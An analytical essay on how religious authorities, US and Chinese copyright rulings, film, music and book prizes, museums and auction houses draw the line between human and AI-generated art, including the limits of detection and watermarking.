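Muslims prostrate themselves when they hear certain verses of the Qur'an. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the main schools of Islamic law, held that someone who hears such a verse from a parrot or an echo doesn't have to, because nobody has recited it, even if the sounds are perfect. The same reasoning fits the wave poem on the beach. Later Hanafi scholars have applied it to recordings, and it would presumably cover a synthetic voice.

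Other Muslim guidance on AI is about whether to trust it. Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian organisation and one of the largest Muslim bodies in the world, ruled in 2023 that Muslims may not rely on AI for religious guidance because nobody can guarantee that its answers are true. A more accurate system would weaken that objection but wouldn't affect the ruling about the parrot.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for its own use of AI in March 2024, including that it will attribute content to AI when people could otherwise be misled about its authenticity, accuracy or authorship. This is narrower than Leo's demand and probably easier to follow, but officials have to guess what will mislead people. For example, a generated photograph of a past church president would need a label, but a generated pattern on a leaflet would not.

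A 2019 joint statement by American evangelical leaders takes a different position, treating AI as evidence of creative abilities unique to human beings. This view credits the engineers, and it is close to the argument from Catholic premises that a model's pictures are indirectly human work. The statement rejects giving machines human worth or identity, but it doesn't address whether a hymn written by a model counts as a hymn.

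In June 2023, more than 300 people in Fürth, Germany, attended a Lutheran service that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had created almost entirely with ChatGPT. Avatars on a screen delivered the sermon and prayers. Some attendees found it better than they expected, but one woman told the Associated Press that it had no heart and no soul. She may have been reacting to the flat delivery, which developers have since greatly improved, or to knowing that the avatars were not actually praying.

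### Objections from artists and believers

The Catholic artists who spoke to the Register want more than the Holy See has offered, something like the law of the scroll applied to pictures. Carr said that AI images should never go in a church, because the artist's prayer and fasting can't bless them and because humans share in God's creative work by making sacred images. Daniel Mitsui, whom the Vatican had commissioned to illustrate a book of rites, thought that even the phrase "AI art" concedes too much. A priest, Joshua Caswell, compared the images to artificial sugar.

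Some of their reasons are weaker than others. Gwyneth Thompson-Briggs, a painter, objected that generated pictures are digital, while oil, marble and gold leaf are beautiful before anyone works on them. That would also exclude the printed holy cards that Catholics have handed out for generations. Several complaints were about extra fingers and sentimental lighting, and newer models have mostly fixed the fingers. Mitsui had a better argument. He drew only in black and white for years before he began using colour, and he argued that a program trained on his earlier pictures could not have predicted the change. But the Church has often wanted makers of sacred images to avoid such changes, as the Russian council did in 1551. The remaining argument is that a sacred image is an offering, and someone has to offer it. If so, a parishioner could offer a generated picture as people offer candles they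 didn't make, though it would be a smaller gift.

Artists who use AI make the opposite objection. Yavuz thinks Leo's division has no place for artists like him, and the best evidence that he has a point is that the Holy See itself chose Herndon and Dryhurst.

Churches already use AI images, which is awkward for both sides. In the autumn of 2024 St Peter's Chapel, a Catholic church in Lucerne, installed a generated Jesus on a screen in a confessional that talked with visitors in about a hundred languages. The chapel meant it as an experiment and told people that it wasn't a confession. Hundreds came, and many said it had helped them. Others thought it blasphemous. Parishes that use generated pictures in posters or newsletters attract less attention, but they have far more influence on what most believers see.

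Any bishop could act on Carr's proposal now, since the Second Vatican Council left it to bishops to judge which works are fit for their churches, but he would have trouble getting evidence of how a work was made. A parish that buys a picture of the Sacred Heart online can't tell by looking whether a person painted it, and the seller may not know. Rabbi Ammi had the same problem, because he had only the scribe's word. Jewish communities deal with it by checking the scribe as well as the parchment, buying scrolls from scribes whose training and character other people vouch for. Catholic churches sometimes know their painters that well when they commission an altarpiece, but almost never when they order a print.

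## How copyright law, prizes, publishers and museums draw the line

American copyright law treats pictures A and B differently even though they look exactly alike. The painter owned the copyright in A as soon as he put the paint on the canvas, while the person who typed the prompt for B almost certainly has no copyright in it. A shop may therefore print B on mugs without paying that person. It would not owe the painter anything either, even though the mugs match his picture, because infringement means copying his work and the shop copied B.

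A rule that separates human from machine work can be based on the maker, the process or the finished object. Officials and juries rarely rely on the object because it seldom shows where it came from. Most of their rules concern the process, so they have the problem of finding out how each work was made.

### A machine as the author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler wanted the law to accept a machine as an author. In 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks running under flowering arches. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described it as "created autonomously by machine", named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author, and listed himself only as the copyright owner. The US Copyright Office refused the application because the author was not human.

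In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, the author's widow or widower can inherit rights in it, and an owner has to sign a document to transfer it. These provisions don't fit a machine, which has no lifespan or spouse and cannot sign documents. Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of what its employees write. The judges answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered" the author, a word Congress would not have needed if companies were ordinary authors.

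This reasoning shows that Congress had people in mind when it wrote the Act, but it doesn't show that a machine can't make art. Amending the Act would not change whether Leo's claim is true.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case without endorsing the lower court's reasoning. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides had also asked the justices to clarify the copyright status of substantially AI-generated works, which they declined to do. The case therefore concerns only who made the work, and it hardly affects pictures B and C, whose makers would apply in their own names.

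### What a prompt contributes

The U.S. Copyright Office took the view on 29 January 2025 that AI output can have copyright "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). American law protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Any painter may paint a bare cherry tree in winter, because that is an idea, but the curve of a particular branch is expression.

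Officials argue that a prompt mostly conveys ideas and that the model supplies the expression. Their example is a long prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe, and an out-of-place human hand. By the same reasoning, a five-word prompt would not make anyone the author of picture B.

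The Office thinks that revising a prompt many times doesn't strengthen a claim to copyright, because the user gets another result to choose from but no more control over it. Officials compared it to rolling the dice again. They also considered the comparison with Jackson Pollock, who could not have foreseen where every drop of paint would land. They replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and used his own body to carry out those choices. Picking one result from many that nobody controlled seemed to them more like tending a garden.

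The Copyright Office's comparison of repeated prompting to rolling dice fits a person who enters the same prompt again and hopes for a better result. It is unfair to someone who revises the prompt in response to the output, because users, unlike dice players, get better with practice. Whether revision adds control is a factual question that depends on the person and the program, but the Office has given one answer for all cases.

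The artist of picture C could get copyright in other ways. She could start from her own drawing and own whatever remains visible of it in the output. She could arrange several generated pictures creatively, as the author of a comic does, and own the arrangement. She could also alter the output enough for the alterations to be protected. A day after publishing its report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey had made by regenerating chosen areas of an image about 35 times. His registration covers how he selected and arranged the generated parts, but not the parts themselves. If C's artist reworked her picture in the same way, she could probably stop someone from copying the whole composition, but not from copying a single branch.

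The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). Officials might therefore decide differently if a program followed prompts closely enough. Leo, by contrast, did not limit his claim to current machines.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen has asked a court to reject the Copyright Office's approach. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) quotes him as saying he entered prompts and revisions into the image generator Midjourney "at least 624 times". He then edited the result.

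Allen applied for registration in September 2022 without mentioning AI, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Officials already knew about the picture because its prize had been in the news. They asked him to leave the Midjourney material out of his claim, he refused, and they denied the application.

In August 2025 Allen asked the federal court in Colorado to decide in his favour without a trial. He argued that nobody accuses him of copying another work, and that a picture that "literally won a state art competition" can't be "garden variety", as IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports. Both points show that the picture is original in the sense of being new and unusual, but the Office objects that Midjourney may have supplied what is unusual about it.

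Allen's better argument concerns the process. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen his costume and arranged the light. The camera recorded the scene by itself, and the Court gave Sarony credit for what he had decided beforehand. Allen did something similar if his revisions gradually brought the figures, the window and the light to where he wanted them, but not if he was waiting for a picture he liked. He could have made 624 revisions either way.

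The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 with *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, in which it also asks the judge to rule in its favour. According to The Fashion Law, the Office bases its position on the long-established requirement of a human author, not on hostility to AI. The judge had still not ruled when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* on 7 July 2026.

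### The contrary ruling in Beijing

In 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it on a Chinese social network. A blogger named Liu illustrated a poem with a copy that no longer had Li's account watermark. On 27 November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that Liu had infringed Li's copyright and ordered her to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

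The judges accepted that Li had not drawn any of the lines himself. But he had chosen the model, written the prompts, listed many things to exclude from the picture, set the technical parameters, and changed some of them after seeing the first results. The judges thought these choices showed his own aesthetic judgement, so they considered the picture his work and the model his tool. They also wanted the law to encourage people to create with new tools.

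The Beijing judges and the US Copyright Office agree that a model can't be an author, and both consider how an image was made. They disagree about whether choosing words and settings counts as expression. Under the Beijing reasoning, picture C belongs outright to its artist, but it's doubtful that picture B belongs to its maker, who adjusted nothing.

Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, but it does not bind other Chinese courts. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright in AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the claimant could not show enough creative input. The Beijing Internet Court itself has since rejected a claim by someone who had no record of how he generated his picture. An artist in China who wants copyright in picture C should therefore save her prompts and her several hundred rejected versions.

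### Film and music prizes

Prize organisers have more freedom than courts, because refusing someone a prize takes away nothing they already own. On 1 May 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences published its rules for the current Oscars season, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars*. Under these rules, a role can compete for an acting award only if it was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a screenplay must be "human-authored". The Academy may also ask filmmakers how they used AI. Spadaro thought the Academy might one day give the screenplay Oscar to a machine, but the current rules don't allow it, however good the screenplay is.

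The Academy is more permissive elsewhere. Its general rule, quoted in Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026), is that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and that voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". The Academy's announcement for the previous season, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, also prohibited public remarks that disparage the techniques used in any film.

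*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction film with entirely AI-generated images that opened in Los Angeles on 4 December, has tested these rules. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year to make it, and human actors performed all the voices. The director, Zack London, compares the generated images to a new form of computer graphics that lets his team do what it could not otherwise afford. The film is therefore like picture C, but on a much larger scale.

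In November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated feature award. Its rules define an animated film as one in which someone gives characters or objects the illusion of life by creating movement for them "by any human means". The Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) lists 38 other films, among them *Toy Story 5*. Computers also calculate much of the movement in films like that one, but animators set the poses and adjust how the characters move between them. If nobody did the equivalent for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the ruling is a fair reading of the definition. Cartoon Contender notes that the film credits people as animation leads, so whether the ruling is fair depends on what they did.

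El Khyat (2026), in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*, reports that the producer, Edward Saatchi, intends to appeal. He can cite *Apollo 10½* (2022), which the Academy first rejected because its animators had traced over footage of actors. The Academy changed its mind after the filmmakers argued that they had used the technique only for outlines, in less than a fifth of the film. But that argument relied partly on a share of running time, which anyone can measure, and timing a film won't show whether its movement came about by human means.

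Saatchi's team has also submitted the film for best director, adapted screenplay and visual effects, and the animation ruling doesn't exclude it from those. The film may therefore have enough human work to qualify for one Oscar but not another, and the Academy has not had to decide whether the film as a whole is human art. Judging each category separately is sensible, because each award honours a particular contribution, and a person may have written the script even if nobody animated the characters.

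The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, follows the same principle. Under a rule it adopted in 2023, only human creators can win, and a work with no human authorship can't compete. A recording may include AI material if the human part is "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial) and is what the category rewards. Someone who writes a song and has a model sing it could enter it for songwriting but not for vocal performance. The Beatles' "Now and Then" won a Grammy in 2025. Software had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old cassette, but Lennon had done the singing.

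### Book prizes and certificates

In November 2025 the organisers of the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified two books, Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train*, because their covers included AI-generated material. Nobody accused either author of using AI to write. The organisers had changed their guidelines in August, but the publisher said this was too late because the covers were already finished. The organisers said the rule protected the creative and copyright interests of writers and illustrators.

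Without that explanation, the decision would be hard to understand, because the covers had no bearing on whether the stories were human art. The rule protects illustrators from losing work to image generators, but it penalises authors, who often have little say over their covers.

In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association announced that authors who had used a language model for part of their work would have to disclose this to Nebula Awards voters, who could then decide for themselves. Members protested, and within days the association apologised and barred any work whose author had used such a model at any point in the writing. The ban is simpler for voters, but word processors and search engines now have language models built in, so an honest novelist who accepted a suggested synonym may have broken the rule without knowing it.

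Since January 2025 the Authors Guild, the main professional organisation for American writers, has let writers print its "Human Authored" mark on a book if they sign a statement that a person wrote it. The Guild allows spelling and grammar checkers and a trivial amount of generated text. Readers can look the book up in a public database, and the Guild can use trademark law against anyone who misuses the mark. A collection that included the widower's four lines about winter would qualify, but one by the poet who worked with a model for months probably would not, however much he had put into it.

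Amazon lets self-publishing authors use AI but requires them to tell the company about any text or pictures a model generated. It counts a passage as AI-generated if a model wrote it, even if the author then rewrote it heavily, but not if the author wrote it and a model polished it. Two writers could therefore produce the same paragraph and only one would have to declare it. By this test, picture C is AI-generated even though its artist reworked it.

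Some editors restrict AI for practical reasons. In February 2023 Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks, alongside about 700 from people. He disliked the stories and could have rejected a few dozen bad ones in an afternoon, but the volume made it impossible to find new writers.

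### Museums and auction houses

Museums do not need a threshold of human contribution, because curators choose works one at a time. In November 2022 the Museum of Modern Art in New York installed Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised* on a large screen in its lobby. Anadol's studio had trained a model on the museum's public data about more than 138,000 works in its collection. The model generated constantly changing abstract shapes that responded to movement in the lobby, sound and the weather. The critic Jerry Saltz called it a glorified lava lamp, but the museum acquired the work in 2023.

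Anadol did not choose each image, so the US Copyright Office might see little of his expression in any one of them. The museum evidently credited him with the whole project, including the choice of data, the training and the way the room affected the result. Herndon and Dryhurst think about *The Call* in the same way. A curator who takes this view can show picture C if the artist's weeks with the model are interesting, but has no reason to show picture B unless its maker has done something with it.

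In 2023 the Mauritshuis in The Hague came closer to judging the object. While Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* was away on loan, the museum invited the public to send in their own versions. It received thousands and hung a few in the painting's place. Julian van Dieken had made one of these with Midjourney and then edited it. Artists protested, and the museum replied that it liked the picture and considered his process creative. That answer seems adequate, since the museum had promised only to display pictures people sent in.

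Auction houses mainly look at the maker's reputation. In February and March 2025 Christie's in New York held a sale of AI art called *Augmented Intelligence*, which included works by Anadol, Herndon and Dryhurst, and Harold Cohen. More than 6,000 people signed an open letter asking the house to cancel it. They objected that many of the works came from models that companies had trained on copyrighted art without a licence and then used to compete with the artists. Christie's replied that the artists in the sale had established practices, some with works in museum collections, and that in most cases they had trained the models on their own material.

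Christie's went ahead with the sale, which brought in about $729,000, somewhat more than the house had expected. Christie's defense of the sale would not cover picture B, whose maker has no practice and used somebody else's model, and it would cover C only if the artist was already known. The signatories' complaint, by contrast, applies equally to B and C if the underlying model learned from unlicensed pictures, and it doesn't apply to Cohen, who wrote AARON's rules himself. Neither side based its argument on what a picture is.

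Buyers will also pay extra because a machine was involved. In November 2024 Sotheby's sold a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot, for $1.08 million, several times the estimate, although people had helped assemble the final canvas. The buyer presumably wanted one of the first works by a robot artist, as a collector might want the first photograph of a city. So art buyers agree with Leo that origin matters, but not about which origin is better.

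### Finding out how a work was made

All these rules depend on knowing how a work was made, and nobody can be sure of that from the work alone. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo with its head tucked out of sight in the AI category of a photography competition. The judges gave it third place, and it also won the public vote. The organisers disqualified it after he told them it was real.

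Early AI-text detectors were poor. In OpenAI's own tests, its detector caught only 26 per cent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written by non-native speakers for an English test, and on average the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes on passages of a few hundred words, but short texts remain difficult.

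When few entrants cheat, even a good detector can flag many innocent writers for each cheat it catches. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 stories, 50 of them machine-written, and the organisers use a detector that catches 90 per cent of machine stories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. It will flag 45 machine stories and nine or ten human ones, so about one flagged writer in six will be innocent. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of human stories, more than half of the flagged writers will be innocent. Organisers can reasonably use a detector to decide whom to question, but they should not disqualify anyone on its result alone.

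A detector is also of little use for picture C. It might show that a model produced the image, which the artist doesn't deny, but the Copyright Office and the Recording Academy need to know how much she contributed.

Most organisations therefore rely on people's word. Applicants for copyright in the United States must declare any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and a knowingly false statement can bring a fine of up to $2,500. Allen's first application shows how much this depends on honesty, because officials learned from publicity, not from the application, that he had used Midjourney. Declarations work best when people have something to lose if they are caught lying. A novelist who falsely claims the Authors Guild's mark risks her career if her chat logs become public, while an anonymous print seller risks very little.

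Provenance metadata is a more technical kind of testimony. A group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft developed Content Credentials, a record that a camera or program attaches to a file. The record lists what made the file and how someone edited it, and it includes a digital fingerprint of the image. The camera or program signs the record with a secret key, so anyone can check whether the image or the record has changed since. But a screenshot does not include the record, and a missing record proves nothing, because most files never had one. A person could also display picture B on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, and the credentials would correctly record that a camera took the photograph.

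The European Union has required marks on AI output since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). The duty covers both companies that make AI and those that use it (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the date as 2 December, which appears to be the end of a grace period for systems already on the market.

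The EU's AI Act requires the company that provides a model to mark the model's pictures, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. This covers both B and C, whatever the artist contributed, though tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Whoever publishes the output has a separate duty to tell the audience that AI was used, but only in certain cases, chiefly deepfakes. The Act defines these as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Picture B probably needs no visible label because it shows no particular tree, but it probably would need one if its maker presented it as a photograph of the brother's tree. For evidently artistic work, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the audience's enjoyment, which is a much lighter demand than Leo made of media companies in January.

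Marking text is harder than marking pictures because a plain text file can carry a hidden signal only in its choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one method in 2023. Before the model writes each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the program slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary writing of 1,000 words should contain about 500 of them, give or take 16. If a text contains 600, chance is not a believable explanation. A four-line poem of 30 words should contain about 15. The same degree of favouring would raise that to 18, but a count of 18 or more happens by chance nearly one time in five. So this method could not distinguish the model's four lines about winter from the widower's.

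*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark the text Claude writes, and that experts reject the claim that such marks make AI writing worse. Someone who wants to hide a mark in prose can usually do so by paraphrasing the text or having another model paraphrase it. The EU's marking requirement will therefore mostly identify AI text from people who have no reason to deceive readers.

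### What the thresholds protect

The table shows how the main rules would treat the three pictures if each were a suitable entry, such as a book cover, a film or a poem.

| Rule | What it mainly tests | A (painted) | B (one prompt) | C (weeks with a model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Process, with a human maker | Protected | Not protected | Protected for the artist's own changes and arrangement |
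| *Li v. Liu* | Process | Protected | Doubtful | Protected |
| Oscar for animation | Process | Eligible | Ineligible | Probably ineligible |
| Grammys | Maker, and the human share of the process | Eligible | Ineligible | Eligible for what the artist did |
| Ockham covers | Process | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| "Human Authored" mark | Process | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Museums | Maker and process, sometimes the object | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
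| Christie's AI sale | Maker's reputation | Outside its subject | No | If the artist is established |
| EU machine-readable mark | Process | No mark | Mark | Mark |

The rules agree about picture A and mostly agree about B. Organisations use words like "sufficient" and "meaningful" because of cases like picture C. Disqualifying every work made with software would exclude most films and records, while setting no limit would make the output of Thaler's machine eligible for prizes. A vague threshold lets officials judge hard cases individually, but it leaves artists unsure where they stand.

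A threshold does not by itself show whether the people who set it believe in a difference in kind. Human contribution comes in degrees, but the law often turns degrees into kinds, as when it makes people adults at eighteen. One test is whether a rule's defenders would still want it if the harm behind it disappeared. The signatories of the Christie's letter would lose their stated objection if every model learned from licensed work. Clarke could open his magazine to machine stories if only three arrived each month. The New Zealand organisers might relent if illustrators had all the work they wanted. These rules and objections protect incomes and time, and someone who thinks AI-generated and human art are the same kind of thing can support all of them.

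American copyright rests mostly on incentives, since the Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress. A model doesn't need an incentive to make an image, but the person using it might, as the Beijing judges thought. The Copyright Office argued that large amounts of easily made machine work could crowd out human authors, so protecting it would defeat the purpose of the law. This is a prediction about markets that evidence could disprove.

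The Academy's rule on screenplays would probably survive the test, because its members would hardly want to honour a machine's script even if no writer lost a job. They need not think the script differs in kind from a human one. A prize rewards somebody's achievement, and if nobody wrote the script, there is nobody to reward. Dutton's argument about performances is enough to justify the rule. The "Human Authored" mark needs even less justification, since readers may want to know that a person wrote a book for the same reason they want to know where their coffee was grown.

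Copyright law distinguishes works by their origin more sharply than most philosophers do. In 1936 the American judge Learned Hand imagined a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic wrote the same poem. Hand thought the man would be an author and could stop people from copying his ode, though not from copying Keats's. So the law, like Savile and unlike Goodman, counts two works where the words are the same. By the same reasoning, the widower owns his four lines even if a model produced them first.

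But the law draws this line only for its own purposes, and the line varies by country. Since 1988, British law has given copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating it, though in 2024 the government asked whether to abolish that provision. Picture B could therefore have a copyright owner in London and none in New York, and the artist of picture C could own the copyright in all of it in Beijing but only part of it in Denver. An ontological difference of the kind Leo has in mind would not vary by country.
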